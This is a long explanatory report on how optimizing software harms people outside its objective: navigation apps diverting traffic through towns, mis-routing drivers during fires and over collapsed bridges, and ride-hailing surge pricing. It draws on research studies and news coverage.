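| 100% | 1.00 | 0.20 | 1.20 |

If c is 1 or more, the best split sends nobody down the shortcut. However, all the drivers take the shortcut whatever c is, because c is not part of any driver's travel time.

A toll on the shortcut could correct this. With c at 0.2, the right toll is worth 0.6 units of time, made up of 0.4 for the delay each car causes other drivers and 0.2 for the residents. When 40% of drivers use the shortcut, its travel time and toll add up to 0.4 + 0.6 = 1, the same as the highway, so nobody gains by switching. The town could instead slow the shortcut by 0.6, which produces the same 40% split, but drivers then lose time instead of paying a toll, and every driver spends a full hour on the road. The total is 1.08, which is better than 1.20 but much worse than the 0.84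 that a toll achieves.

### Externality, scope misspecification or reward hacking

The delay that app users cause other drivers comes from scope misspecification, as in the earlier example of the four-minute detour. The harm to residents is an externality, and better traffic data would not reduce it because the objective has no term for it.

Whether this is also reward hacking, as *Correlated Proxies* defines it, depends on how many people use the app. If the base policy is driving before the app existed, with everyone on the highway, the total cost is 1. At half adoption the total falls to 0.85, even with residents included. At full adoption it rises to 1.20, which is worse than under the base policy and so meets the definition. If only drivers count, full adoption returns the cost to 1, and the definition is not met. The software and its objective are the same at every level of adoption,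 so a test at low adoption would not reveal the problem.

Scope misspecification is the more useful label for these apps because it applies at every level of adoption. It also shows that the fix is to include more people in the objective the apps optimize.

### Effects on local roads and total delay

*Integration of Information Patterns in the Modeling and Design of Mobility Management* (2017) models the I-210 freeway near Los Angeles and two parallel arterials, the main surface roads that drivers use as detours. With no app users, most traffic stays on the slow freeway while the arterials run freely. As more drivers use an app, cars move to the arterials, until at about 17% adoption all three routes take the same time. In Pigou's example, this happens only at 100% adoption. A minority of drivers may therefore be enough to eliminate the time saved by taking a detour.

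According to *Socially-Aware Evaluation Framework for Transportation* (2021), most earlier studies modelled a single corridor or small network and found that congestion rose with app use. Models of whole cities give more favourable results. In *Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps*, Arora, Li and colleagues (2021) simulated Salt Lake City with 45,000 road segments. For each hour from 7 a.m. to 7 p.m. on a day in December 2020, they compared traffic on routes taken from users' location histories with traffic when some cars took the fastest route at current speeds instead. The number of rerouted cars matched the number of real requests to Google Maps.

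The rerouted cars saved 6.5% of their travel time on average, and those whose route actually changed saved 12.5%. Arora and colleagues, who all worked at Google, report no results for other drivers or for different types of street, so the savings may have come partly at other people's expense. Traffic was light because of the pandemic. The team expects larger savings in heavier traffic, though crowding on the faster routes could also reduce them, as in Pigou's example.

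*Simulating the Impact of Dynamic Rerouting on Metropolitan-Scale Traffic Systems* (2022) measures delay for all drivers. It simulates 19 million trips in one day on about a million road segments in the San Francisco Bay Area. Cars with rerouting enabled look for a faster path when congestion on their current one passes a threshold. Total delay falls as the share of these cars rises from 0 to 100%, but the comparison overstates the benefit of rerouting. The other cars always follow the route that would be fastest on empty roads, whereas real commuters learn to avoid a road that jams every morning.

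In the same simulation, raising the threshold for rerouting greatly reduced the number of diversions but increased total delay. Residents might welcome a compromise in which apps ignore small time savings, since it would probably spare some side streets, but drivers would lose time overall.

Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024) found that traffic moved towards large roads instead. In *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*, they simulated the morning peak in Florence, Milan and Rome, using routes from Bing Maps, Google Maps, Mapbox and TomTom. They raised the share of cars following an app from 0 to 100% in steps of ten points, and ran each step ten times with a different selection of cars. They measured route diversity by counting the road segments that at least one car used. This count rose very slightly at low adoption, then fell by 12–14% in Florence, 4–7%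 in Milan and 10–14% in Rome at full adoption.

Highways and major arterials make up about 6% of these networks. Between no adoption and full adoption, their share of carbon dioxide emissions rose from 18% to 36% in Florence, from 10% to 26% in Milan and from 26% to 34% in Rome. The effect on total emissions depended on the city and the app. In heavy traffic in Milan, full adoption of Google Maps or a TomTom service cut emissions by 19–22%. In Rome, high adoption of Bing Maps raised them by up to 9%. TomTom's eco-routing, which accounts for each car's fuel use, showed the same general pattern as the others, because many cars taking the same economical route can still congest it.

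The simulation did not include the conditions behind the complaints from towns beside motorways, so these findings do not necessarily contradict them. Cornacchia and colleagues requested routes for future dates, so the services used typical traffic instead of live speeds, and no simulated driver was sent through a village because of a crash on the motorway. The study also left out Waze because it had no public interface for requesting routes. The simulated drivers without an app may also use small streets more than real drivers do, because the simulation imitates imperfect knowledge by multiplying each road segment's travel time by a random number between 1 and 5 before choosing a route. However, other upper limits gave consistent results.

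Both patterns can occur at once. Across a whole city, apps may concentrate traffic on main roads, while a town next to a regular bottleneck gets more traffic at rush hour. Testing this on real streets is difficult because nobody can rerun a morning without the apps. When Johnson, Lieberman and colleagues began working with five US communities in 2020, local staff asked how they could be certain that apps were causing their traffic problems.

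### Scenic and safe routes

Changing the routing objective does not necessarily protect neighbourhoods. Johnson, Henderson and colleagues (2017), in *Beautiful…but at What Cost?*, replaced travel time with other goals and measured where the traffic went. They generated about 5,000 random trips in each of San Francisco, New York, London and Manila, and also used real taxi trips for the first two cities.

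The scenic method takes up to 1,000 of the fastest paths between two points and chooses the most beautiful, judged by the words attached to photographs and tweets from each place. The safe method is modeled on a feature Waze introduced in Rio de Janeiro, which offered routes around 25 areas it considered dangerous. The safe method excludes the tenth of census tracts with the most recorded crime per unit of area, but still allows highways that pass through them.

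Scenic routes in San Francisco cut the share of travel time on highways by about 70%. Across the four cities, the share of travel time on slow neighbourhood roads tended to be 25–50% higher for scenic routes than for the fastest routes. Safe routes moved traffic out of the blocked tracts and onto highways and surrounding roads. The table shows the average median household income in the areas that gained and lost traffic.

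| Trips | Safe: areas gaining | Safe: areas losing | Scenic: areas gaining | Scenic: areas losing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, taxi | $76,660 | $59,279 | $97,639 | $92,135 |
| San Francisco, random | $87,352 | $72,566 | $93,579 | $99,039 |
| New York, taxi | $91,870 | $98,779 | $91,737 | $88,209 |
| New York, random | $59,110 | $60,338 | $56,885 | $55,902 |

In San Francisco, safe routing moved traffic towards richer areas for both taxi trips and random trips. In New York, it moved taxi traffic towards poorer areas, and the differences for random trips were within the margin of error. Scenic routing in San Francisco moved traffic towards richer areas for one set of trips and towards poorer areas for the other. A result from one city is therefore weak evidence about another. It is also unclear which areas benefit, since less traffic makes a street quieter but can take customers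 away from its shops.

Johnson, Henderson and colleagues also checked routes from Google Maps and MapQuest and found no major externalities. However, they compared these routes with a computed fastest route, so they could not have detected any harm that fastest-route navigation itself causes. They also computed the fastest route from speed limits instead of live traffic, and collected only the directions offered at the start of a trip, before an app could suggest a detour around a queue.

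### What towns tried

Leonia is near the George Washington Bridge, which leads into New York City. As more drivers used Waze, rush-hour traffic filled the town, and Leonia closed its streets to non-residents. Reason's *The War on Waze*, a 2018 article critical of such measures, reports that the ban reduced traffic on residential streets. Some local businesses said their sales had dropped by as much as 40%, and opponents sued the town for closing public roads to the public. Kulynych and colleagues cite an August 2018 ruling that the ordinance was invalid.

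In Los Angeles, the complaints came from hillside neighbourhoods such as Sherman Oaks. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 226* collects press reports from 2017 and 2018, including one about a couple who learned that the city planned to block their street every rush hour to stop app traffic. In 2018 a city councillor, David Ryu, urged the city attorney to take legal action against Waze. Fremont, a Californian suburb beside a congested interstate, delayed the traffic signals on its main boulevards and restricted turns at rush hour. The street block and the signal delays would also affect residents.

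People in Takoma Park, Maryland, and in Tel Aviv tried to mislead Waze by reporting accidents and speed traps that did not exist. This does not work, according to Reason, because other users soon drive through and find the road clear, and Waze suspends whoever made the report. Kulynych and colleagues list a more elaborate method from security research, in which simulated phones imitate slow traffic. This is harder to contradict because it falsifies the speed readings.

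The French towns relied mostly on road design. Tremuson, a town of fewer than 2,200 people in western France, lies near an often congested expressway, and its mayor told AlgorithmWatch that apps sent heavy lorries through the centre as soon as delays appeared. His predecessor had commissioned traffic-calming work, but it did not stop the traffic. In Rungis, near Paris, the problem was partly due to Waze's map, which had streets in the wrong categories and did not account for a new bypass. Volunteer editors worked with the town to improve the map, but six months later residents and shopkeepers disagreed about whether anything had changed.

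### Slowing streets on purpose

Kulynych and colleagues calculated which streets a town should slow so that Waze would stop recommending them. They assume that Waze sends cars through town whenever some path from the highway exit to the next entrance is quicker than the highway. Slowing the quickest street is often not enough, because Waze will then recommend the next quickest. The calculation illustrates their wider proposal for people outside a system to counter its optimization.

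Suppose one street through town takes 6 minutes and another takes 7, and the town can increase each time by up to 25%. If the highway takes 6.5 minutes, the town needs to slow only the quicker street to make the highway the fastest route. If the highway takes 7.2 minutes, the town has to slow both streets. If the highway takes 8 minutes, the town cannot make it the fastest route, because the quicker street can take at most 7.5.

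For a real street network, they choose the streets to slow by solving this problem:

minimize Σ c(s) × μ(s)

subject to Σ [t(s) + μ(s) × Δt(s)] ≥ t* for every path through town

Here s is a segment of street, t(s) is the time it takes to drive now, and Δt(s) is the time the town can add, for example with speed bumps or stop signs. The variable μ(s) is 1 if the town slows the segment and 0 otherwise. The weight c(s) is the segment's length, assuming that changing longer streets disturbs the town more. The first sum covers all segments, and the second covers those on one path. The highway takes time t*. The solution slows the smallest total length of street that makes every path through town at least as slow as the highway.

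Leonia's road network has 661 segments. With no changes, crossing the town takes 4 minutes, and diverted traffic arrives once the highway slows to about 31 mph. If the town can increase travel times on chosen streets by up to 25%, it can keep that traffic out until the highway slows to 26 mph. With increases of up to 75%, it can do so until the highway slows to 19 mph. On a street where cars travel at 25 mph, a 25% longer travel time means driving at 20 mph, and a 75% longer one means about 14 mph.

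Lieusaint, a larger town near Paris, takes 7 minutes to cross and receives diverted traffic when the highway slows to 16 mph. Making the crossing take up to 75% longer keeps that traffic out until the highway slows to about 10 mph. In both towns, no plan works when the highway is at a complete standstill, because even a very slow street is then quicker.

This protection also slows residents' own driving. Kulynych and colleagues measured the percentage increase in the average driving time between all pairs of points in town. The increase was much larger with the 75% limit than with the 25% limit, and larger in Lieusaint than in Leonia. No trip can lengthen by more than the limit, and most lengthen by less because they include some unchanged streets. For example, a resident who spends 2 minutes of a 4-minute trip on slowed streets would lose up to 1.5 minutes under the 75% limit, or 30 seconds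 under the 25% limit.

The calculation assumes typical street speeds and leaves out the congestion that diverted cars would cause in town. It also depends on drivers slowing down. According to the map editor who spoke to AlgorithmWatch, Waze does not use legal speed limits to choose routes, so a new sign that everyone ignores would not change its routes. Another editor said that the algorithm eventually responds when measured speeds fall. Kulynych and colleagues acknowledge that even a successful plan is likely to send the traffic to another town. The sociologist Antoine Courmont told AlgorithmWatch that some municipalities already worry about diverting traffic to their neighbours.

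### The case for using every street

Streets are public, and the people who object to through traffic also drive through other people's towns. Navigation apps show everyone the shortcuts that local drivers have always known, and Courmont describes them as an extension of an old and legal practice. Everyone's taxes help maintain these roads, so they should not be reserved at rush hour for those who can afford to live on them.

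The traffic would also exist without the apps. In Los Angeles County, according to Reason, the length of highway lanes grew by 3.5%, from 21,085 miles in 2001 to 21,826 in 2016, while commuters' daily driving rose by some 10 million miles. If a highway is full and a parallel street is nearly empty, moving some cars to the street can save far more time than it adds. In Pigou's example this saves a quarter of all driving time, and in the Bay Area simulation total delay fell as more cars rerouted.

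Keeping cars on highways still exposes the people who live nearby to noise and fumes. Cornacchia and colleagues warn that concentrating traffic on large roads adds to pollution in the neighbourhoods along them, which are often on the edge of the city, and may widen existing inequalities. A town that keeps traffic off its quiet streets may be protecting people who were already better off.

This is a strong argument against outright bans, but it does not show that drivers will divide themselves well between routes on their own. Spreading traffic is beneficial up to a point, and neither drivers nor app companies have any reason to stop there. Reason itself accepts that moving large amounts of traffic onto neighbourhood streets is inefficient. Its expert, who works for the foundation that publishes the magazine, recommends building more roads and charging drivers according to congestion. In Pigou's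 example, the charge would have to apply to the shortcut, because a toll on the highway alone would give drivers another reason to avoid the highway. Reason proposes tolling a stretch of highway long enough that few drivers could avoid all of it.

The case is also weaker where the street is a poor substitute for the highway. An extra car in a village may delay a bus or an ambulance, or drive past a school. Simulations of travel time and emissions do not include any of these effects.

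### Rules for apps and roads in 2025 and 2026

The problem has continued since the protests of the 2010s. In the Swiss canton of Uri, queues form on the A2 motorway at the Gotthard tunnel, which carried almost 7.1 million vehicles in 2024. Navigation systems then send transit traffic along the valley road, where it delays local buses, deliveries and emergency vehicles. More than 3,000 people signed a petition for protection, which reached the cantonal government in February 2023. Zeiter and colleagues report that the canton has since closed ramps at key motorway entrances and lowered speeds on the A2. They object that these measures address the diversion but not residents' exposure to polluted air, and they have built an open-source simulation that estimates exposure in six villages.

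A French decree of August 2022 addresses the routes that navigation apps recommend. It is meant to discourage the mass use of secondary roads by through traffic, and AlgorithmWatch describes it as the first of its kind. The responsible authorities can mark sections of road that should not serve as relief routes in BD Topo, a national database that the mapping institute IGN manages with the transport ministry. Any app can look up these sections, so a small town does not have to negotiate with each company separately. In 2023 it was still too early to tell whether the decree would reduce traffic, and Apple, Google and Waze did not comment.

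Through its Waze for Cities programme, Waze also receives reports of roadworks and events from local authorities and gives them information on speeds and accidents. A councillor in Rungis told AlgorithmWatch that small towns rarely have the staff to make full use of the programme. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to assess the systemic risks they create, including risks to public security and well-being. Cornacchia and colleagues suggest that cities could support these assessments by simulating traffic with and without an app, then asking the provider to reduce the app's effects near schools and hospitals. The duty they describe is to understand a risk, and it does not specify which streets an app may use.

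A provider could discourage use of a marked road by adding a penalty to the road's travel time when it calculates routes. In Pigou's example with c at 0.2, a penalty of 0.6 would put 40% of drivers on the shortcut, as the toll did, but nobody would have to pay or wait. The average trip would take 0.76. However, the shortcut would then take only 0.4, so a rival app without the penalty could offer anyone on the highway a trip 60% shorter. A provider that accounts for harm to residents therefore risks losing users to one that does not, unless the same rule applies to all providers.

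## Travel-time predictions when roads suddenly change

A navigation app compares routes by predicting how long each will take. It bases these predictions on the speeds that phones are recording now and those they recorded at the same hour in earlier weeks. The predictions are good on ordinary days, but they can be badly wrong when a fire has emptied a road or a bridge on the route no longer exists, because the speed data may not reflect the danger.

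### How Google Maps predicts a travel time

*ETA Prediction with Graph Neural Networks in Google Maps* (Derrow-Pinion, She and colleagues, 2021) describes a travel-time model that Google put into service. It is a graph neural network, a type of model for data that form a network, in this case road segments that average 50–100 metres in length. The model processes the segments in chains of about 20, called supersegments, which follow routes that many drivers take.

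The model receives each segment's length, road class, and average speed and travel time in each of the last 17 two-minute windows. It also receives the segment's past speeds and travel times for that hour and day of the week, averaged over 17 weeks. The model passes information between adjacent segments, so a queue at one junction can raise the predicted time for the road leading to it.

The model is trained on the times that real journeys took. Each example is one crossing of a supersegment, and the Los Angeles training set held 661 million crossings of about 16,000 supersegments. The penalty for a wrong prediction grows with the square of the error up to 400 seconds and linearly beyond that, so a one-hour error counts about a fifth as much as under a purely squared penalty. This stops a few odd trips from distorting the model, but it also gives less weight to the rare days when a road really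 was blocked.

Traffic can change before a driver reaches the far end of a route, so Google trains separate models for now and for 10, 20, 30 and 60 minutes ahead. If the first stretch takes 15 minutes, the app estimates the travel time for the next by interpolating between the 10-minute and 20-minute predictions. Live speeds help most when predicting travel soon after departure. In New York, predictions from live speeds alone had a typical error of 42 seconds per supersegment for immediate travel, compared with 48 seconds for past speeds alone. For travel an hour later, the errors were 70 and 52 seconds. The network combines both kinds of data, and its errors were 37 seconds for immediate travel and 47 seconds for travel an hour later.

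Derrow-Pinion and colleagues also measured errors over whole trips during one week in January 2021. The table gives the root mean square error in seconds, an average that gives large errors more weight.

| City | Live speeds only | Past speeds only | Graph neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 130 | 155 | 119 |
| Los Angeles | 154 | 171 | 138 |
| Tokyo | 212 | 250 | 182 |
| Singapore | 128 | 139 | 109 |

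A simpler network that ignores how the segments connect came within about a second of these results in every city, so most of the gain seems to come from learning how to combine live and past speeds. The comparison with simple averages somewhat favors both networks, because only the networks had fallback models for roads without data.

Google also counts the trips whose prediction error exceeds a threshold, but Derrow-Pinion and colleagues do not state the threshold. *Traffic prediction with advanced Graph Neural Networks* (Lange and Perez, 2020) reports improvements of 51% in Taichung, 43% in Sydney and 37% in Osaka. Predictions were already accurate for over 97% of trips worldwide. If 3% of Sydney's trips had inaccurate predictions before, a 43% cut would leave 1.7%.

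### The pandemic and the choice of past data

*Google Maps 101* (Lau, 2020) reports that worldwide traffic fell by up to 50% when lockdowns started in early 2020. Past speeds had been a reliable guide to traffic for most of the 13 years in which Google Maps had shown it. Now roads that used to be congested at eight o'clock on a Monday were clear. This is concept shift, because the same road at the same hour had a different travel time.

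Suppose a rush-hour trip took 20 minutes before a lockdown and 12 minutes afterwards. Two weeks into the lockdown, a 17-week average is still (15 × 20 + 2 × 12)/17 ≈ 19 minutes, while a two-week average is 12. Google changed its models to prioritize patterns from the last two to four weeks. Lau gives no figures for how much the change helped.

A shorter window makes the average noisier. For a given hour and weekday, 17 weeks supply 17 readings and two weeks supply two. If the weeks vary independently, the two-week average is about 2.9 times as noisy. The app can correct the error with live speeds on a busy road, but it may have no live speeds for a quiet one.

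Derrow-Pinion and colleagues tried to choose test regions where the pandemic had disturbed traffic least, so their results measure performance under regular conditions and are weak evidence of performance under irregular ones. The pandemic also lasted long enough for new data to accumulate, but a wildfire can block a road and burn out before the next week's data arrives.

### Why an evacuated road can look fast

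Suppose a trip normally takes 15 minutes by motorway and 20 minutes by a hillside road. A fire breaks out, and police close the motorway and evacuate the hillside. The motorway traffic fills the remaining main roads, where the trip now takes 50 minutes. The few cars still moving on the hillside meet no traffic, and at their speeds the trip would take 14 minutes.

Live readings stop once the last car has left. Google's developer documentation explains that travel-time predictions for roads with few live signals rely more heavily on historical data, which in this example means the usual 20 minutes. Both 14 and 20 minutes are far below 50, so the app recommends the hillside road unless somebody has marked it as closed.

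The published model can mistake an unusable road for a free-flowing one because roads with high speeds in its training data were almost always usable. A common explanation for this mistake is that the software has learned that few cars mean free-flowing traffic, but the published model has no input for the number of cars.

More training data of the same kind would not necessarily help, because every example is a completed crossing. The data include fast travel times from drivers who get through a roadblock, but nothing from drivers who turn back.

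The prediction may also be correct. If the hillside road is still passable, driving past the burning houses might take 14 minutes. The fault then lies in the proxy objective, which measures travel time but not danger, so a more accurate prediction would not change the recommendation.

An outdated map is a different problem from an unreported closure. A map may still show a bridge that collapsed years ago, even if somebody has reported the collapse to the provider, and better handling of reports would fix this. When nobody has reported a closure, the provider needs somebody on the ground to send a report or software that can infer the closure from missing traffic.

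### The Los Angeles fires of December 2017

Wildfires in Los Angeles and Ventura counties led to evacuation orders affecting nearly 200,000 people, according to Business Insider. On 6 December 2017 the Los Angeles police warned drivers to be cautious with navigation apps near the fires. A Los Angeles Times reporter's post, preserved in the AI Incident Database, explained that the apps were steering people onto "more open routes", which were streets in burning neighbourhoods. In a story carried by the television station KARE 11, one driver wrote that Waze had offered to save him 8 minutes with a route through a fire beside the 405 freeway. Officials at roadblocks had to turn back cars that apps had directed there, according to Slate's *Can You Trust Navigation Apps During a Major Emergency?* (2017).

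Waze was receiving information about the fires from the city's transport department. On 7 December a spokesperson said the company had closed around 110 road segments in the app, and another report that day gave a figure of about 150. The insurance trade publication Carrier Management (2017) reported that the fires were moving so fast that Waze had difficulty keeping up. Waze also said the police warning relied on information from Wednesday morning.

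It is less clear that anyone was harmed by following an app. According to Jalopnik's *LA Police Ask Drivers To Avoid Using Navigation Apps*, a police spokesperson told the car site that the department knew of no specific driver whom an app had led to a fire, and described the warning as preventive. The headline of LAist's *LAPD warns navigation apps sent drivers into Skirball Fire zone*, however, implies that drivers reached the fire. On 8 December, city councillor Paul Koretz introduced a motion stating that apps had guided drivers into evacuation areas and caused congestion where officials were closing streets, as Orange County Coast reported. Those cars could have delayed people trying to leave, including people without an app.

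### Two bridges

Philip Paxson drowned on 30 September 2022 when his car fell into Snow Creek in Hickory, North Carolina. According to his family's lawsuit, he was following Google Maps home from his daughter's birthday party, and the route crossed a bridge that had partly collapsed in 2013. The bridge had no barricade. The family sued Google for negligence, the Associated Press reported (Schoenbaum, 2023).

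The court filing includes emails from a Hickory resident who used the map's "suggest an edit" feature in September 2020 to report that Google was directing drivers over the collapsed bridge. In November 2020 Google confirmed it had received her report and was reviewing the change. The family claims that Google did nothing more, as Schoenbaum also reported. Google expressed sympathy and said it was reviewing the lawsuit.

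It was unclear who was responsible for the bridge itself. The state highway patrol said that no local or state authority maintained it and that the original builder's company had dissolved, according to an Associated Press report relayed by *Vừa dự tiệc sinh nhật 9 tuổi của con gái về*, an article in the Vietnamese magazine *Phụ nữ và Gia đình*. The lawsuit also alleges that private companies were responsible for the bridge and the land. Coverage of the filing describes no court ruling on these allegations.

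In November 2024 three men on their way from Noida to a wedding died when their car fell from an unfinished bridge into the Ramganga River near Bareilly, in northern India. Police said Google Maps had led the driver onto the unsafe route (Udayavani, 2024). They opened a case against four Public Works Department engineers and an unnamed Google Maps official (Deccan Herald, *PWD, Google Maps officials booked in Bareilly bridge death case*). In India, opening a case starts a criminal investigation and is not a finding of guilt. Google said it would cooperate (Kerala Kaumudi, *Probe against Google Maps after car falls into river*, 2024).

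Deccan Chronicle's *3 Killed in UP Bridge Accident, Google Maps Blamed* reports that the bridge lacked adequate barricades or warning signs and that local people described several earlier accidents there. ETV Bharat's *Bareilly Bridge Accident* reports that the department installed barriers and Google removed the route only after the deaths. Whether anybody had told Google about the bridge beforehand is unclear, so this could be either an outdated map or an unreported closure.

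In both cases, a barrier across the road would probably have prevented the deaths, whatever the app displayed. It would also have protected drivers who were not using an app.

### Floods and roadworks in 2026

In a similar incident in Malaysia in July 2026, five Chinese nationals were hurt when their car left an unopened stretch of road and fell into an excavation for a culvert. The driver had been using a navigation app, according to Gazeta.ru's *Водитель доверился навигатору и упал с пассажирами в карьер* (2026). Police opened an investigation into careless driving and warned that maps may be slow to show temporary closures.

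Water is harder to map because the same road can be safe in the morning and impassable by evening. On 3 January, a navigation system directed five travellers in Thailand into an underpass flooded by a high tide. Their van began to float, but police rescued them unhurt, according to The Thaiger's *Rama 2 Flood Rescue*. Mint's *Wrong turn?* reports that an Amazon driver in England followed GPS directions onto the Broomway, a tidal path suitable only for walkers with a guide, and had to abandon the van as the water rose.

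A family in Hapur, northern India, was avoiding a road closed for repairs. Google Maps suggested an alternative that took them through standing water in the dark, and their car slid into a deep drain. Firefighters needed nearly two hours to rescue all five people, according to Hindustan Times' *UP family following Google Maps lands in drain, rescued after 2 hours*. Routing drivers around a real closure can therefore send them onto a road whose condition nobody has checked.

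These incidents cannot show how common such errors are. People were driving over a billion kilometres a day with Google Maps in 2020, and newspapers do not report when an app correctly routes a driver around a closed road.

### Who bears the errors

Google's roughly one million supersegments cover most freeways, major arterials and popular shortcuts in cities. Less busy streets get simpler models that predict each segment separately. These streets also have fewer phones supplying live speeds, so the app is more likely to depend on old data in places where few people would notice a change.

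Few trips use these roads, so their errors barely affect an overall average. Derrow-Pinion and colleagues report errors by city but not by neighbourhood or type of road. Longer or slower trips tend to produce larger errors in seconds, so Tokyo's errors, the largest reported, do not by themselves show that its drivers get worse service. The Texas audit described earlier found gaps between neighbourhoods in predictions of where people would go, not how long their trips would take. There is good reason to expect worse predictions on rural roads, but these studies do not measure the difference.

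Several of the drivers were also unfamiliar with the road. The Paxsons had recently moved from Florida, according to the legal site Enjuris, and the men near Bareilly were travelling to a wedding. In November 2023, Google Maps offered drivers returning from Las Vegas a short cut that turned out to be a dirt track in the Mojave Desert. Google apologized, but an Arizona sheriff issued another warning about the app in the summer of 2026, according to *Google Maps les envoie en plein désert, 5 000 dollars de dégâts* (Pujol, 2026).

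Visitors may appear so often simply because they use navigation apps more than local people do. But they also don't know the area well enough to know that a bridge is missing. A missing bridge is also harder to see in the dark, and the crashes in Hickory and Malaysia both happened at night.

### What the repairs cost

Google already uses road-closure reports from local governments and drivers. An official feed can mark an evacuated road as closed regardless of its speed readings, which directly addresses the failure in the Los Angeles fires. But this works only if officials keep up with the fire and one of them is responsible for the road. The Hickory bridge apparently had no public body to report it.

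A false closure can also do a lot of damage. In September 2026 Google Maps showed Scotland's A9, a main road, as closed when it was open, and sent drivers onto a single-track country road. People in three Perthshire villages could not leave home by car, according to *À cause d'un bug, Google Maps envoie de nombreux automobilistes* (Loupia, 2026). *Google Maps Glitch Wreaks Havoc In Scotland* (deCourville, 2026) reports that the traffic problems lasted for days. In Germany, a false closure of the A3 motorway caused queues at its exits and on nearby roads during the morning rush, according to Večernji list's *Tisuće vozača skrenulo s autoceste zbog jedne pogreške*. Again, many of the people affected lived beside the detour.

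Reports from drivers need some protection against errors and against false reports like those from Takoma Park. During the 2017 fires, one Waze user complained of being unable to mark a closed road from outside the area. Google Maps asks drivers to confirm a hazard, and a report that nobody confirms normally expires. That works on a busy road, but if the app has diverted everyone, there may be nobody left to confirm a real hazard. Keeping reports longer risks showing hazards that have already cleared. In October 2026, a glitch left old reports active for hours or days in places such as Chicago, according to *Google Maps is flooded with incident reports that won't go away* (McNeal, 2026).

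Updating predictions more often has limited value. Google stores its predictions in a table that it refreshes regularly, and Derrow-Pinion and colleagues found no measurable loss of accuracy when they lengthened the time between refreshes from 15 seconds to 2 minutes. In an evacuation, if the app has no report that a road is closed, faster updates would only make it register the high speeds on that empty road sooner.

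The app could also abstain, meaning that it declines to recommend a road when conditions are unfamiliar. A lack of traffic can be a sign of such conditions. No car could have crossed the Hickory bridge for nine years, yet the published design includes fallback models that supply a travel time even for segments with no live or past data.

Blocked roads are hard to identify among roads with no live readings because most of those roads are open. Suppose 10,000 roads have had no live reading for an hour, and 5 of them are blocked. A detector that flags 4 of the 5 blocked roads and 2% of the open ones raises 204 alarms, of which only about 2% are correct.

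Whether that is good enough depends on how bad each mistake is. If a detour adds 5 minutes and meeting a roadblock adds 30, avoiding the road saves time on average only when the chance of a blockage exceeds 5/30, or about 17%. The chance after an alarm is lower than that, so the app should ignore the alarm. But if the road might end at a missing bridge, and we count that as 10,000 lost minutes, the threshold falls to 0.05% and the app should avoid the road. An app that optimizes only travel time would use the 17% threshold in both cases.

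Caution would do a lot of harm on a road like the A9, where a false alarm diverts heavy traffic through villages. It would do little harm overall on a bridge that five cars cross each day, but the people who live nearby would keep getting warnings about a road they know is open, and they might be ignoring the warnings by the time it closes.

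## Ride-hailing prices and drivers' pay

Ride-hailing companies such as Uber and Lyft match passengers with nearby drivers and set the price of each trip. When requests in an area exceed the available cars, the app automatically raises prices there, which is called surge pricing. In 2014, surge pricing began in central Sydney while people were trying to get away from a siege. Drivers have also learned to cause surges by logging off together. In Britain, Uber now calculates the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip. Researchers studied drivers' records from before and after that change and found that most of these drivers earned less per hour afterwards, but could not show that the new pricing was the cause.

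### How surge pricing works

Without a surge, the fare depends on the trip's distance and duration. During a surge, the app multiplies that fare by a number that varies across the city. In *An Apology*, Curran (2014) explained on Uber's behalf that surge pricing starts automatically when demand for rides exceeds the supply of cars on the road.

The exact formula is secret, but the steps are simple. Suppose 120 people in one area request a car for a trip that normally costs $20, and 60 drivers are free. The app compares the two counts and sets a multiplier of 1.5, so the trip costs $30. If the company keeps a quarter of the fare, the driver's pay rises from $15 to $22.50. Forty people wait or take a bus, and 20 more drivers log in or arrive from elsewhere. There are now 80 requests for 80 cars, so the multiplier can fall.

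Uber and Lyft do not publish the objective their software optimizes. The likely proxies are completed trips and margin (the part of the fare left after paying the driver), because the companies earn money only when a trip takes place. The claimed benefits of surge pricing are short waits for passengers and fair earnings for drivers.

A count of completed trips leaves out the time drivers spend waiting. According to *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025), Uber pays drivers in Britain while they are heading to a pick-up or carrying a passenger, but not between jobs. Suppose 100 drivers share 100 trips an hour and earn £16 per trip, so their average pay is £16 an hour. If 25 more drivers join and the number of trips stays the same, average pay drops to £12.80 an hour. Passengers get a car sooner, and the company's income is unchanged.

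### The economic case for surge pricing

Economists who defend surge pricing argue that it gives scarce cars to the people who value them most and brings out more drivers. In the example above, suppose that 80 of the 120 people would pay up to $60 for the trip and the other 40 would pay up to $25. At the normal price everybody wants a car, so the 60 cars go to whoever books first. On average, 40 cars go to the first group and 20 to the second, so the rides are worth 40 × $60 + 20 × $25 = $2,900 to the passengers.

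At $30, the 40 people with the lower limit drop out. The original 60 cars then provide rides worth $3,600, even if no other drivers come. If 20 more come, the value rises to $4,800. These drivers would not work for $15 a trip but will for $22.50, so suppose each trip costs them $20 in time and fuel, or $400 in total. Subtracting this cost leaves $4,400, about 50% more than without the surge.

Passengers as a group also do better, despite the higher price. The difference between the most they would have paid and what they did pay rises from $1,700 to $2,400. Without the extra drivers, it would have risen only to $1,800. An article on the LSE blog argues that earlier estimates of ride-hailing's benefits left out the value of this incentive to drivers. It suggests that companies could also use higher pay to encourage drivers to serve groups and areas that have traditionally been poorly served.

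The size of the real gain depends on how many drivers respond and how quickly. Outsiders can rarely measure this because they lack data on where drivers were and which requests went unanswered. More drivers can also mean less work for each. Binns and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Abel Brodeur and Kerry Nield, who used changes in New York's weather to show that dynamic pricing can reduce drivers' income.

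The calculation also measures how much people value a trip by what they can pay. A cleaner going home after a night shift may need the car as much as a business traveller does, but if she can spend only $25, the calculation values her ride at less than half of his. It also leaves out the traffic and pollution from the additional cars and assumes that the shortage is real.

### Drivers who log off together

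The app counts only drivers who are logged in, but some who are logged off may be ready to work. In August 2017 the University of Warwick published findings by Mareike Möhlmann, Ola Henfridsson and Lior Zalmanson, who had interviewed drivers in New York and London and analysed 1,012 posts from a drivers' forum. They found that drivers arranged to log off together in large numbers. "Guys stay logged off until surge," one wrote. Others accepted the first passenger of a shared ride and then logged off to avoid detours to pick up more passengers.

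In May 2019 the television station WJLA (ABC7) reported that drivers at Reagan National Airport, near Washington, were logging off together several times a night to raise prices. The car park held 120 to 150 drivers, according to a copy of the report in the Platform Cooperativism Resource Library. One driver explained that they knew when planes would land and all turned off their apps five minutes before. The price rose by $10, $12 or sometimes $19, ABC7 reported, and the drivers logged back in to collect it. If 40 passengers each paid an extra $12, they would pay $480 more in total, even though at least three drivers were waiting for each passenger.

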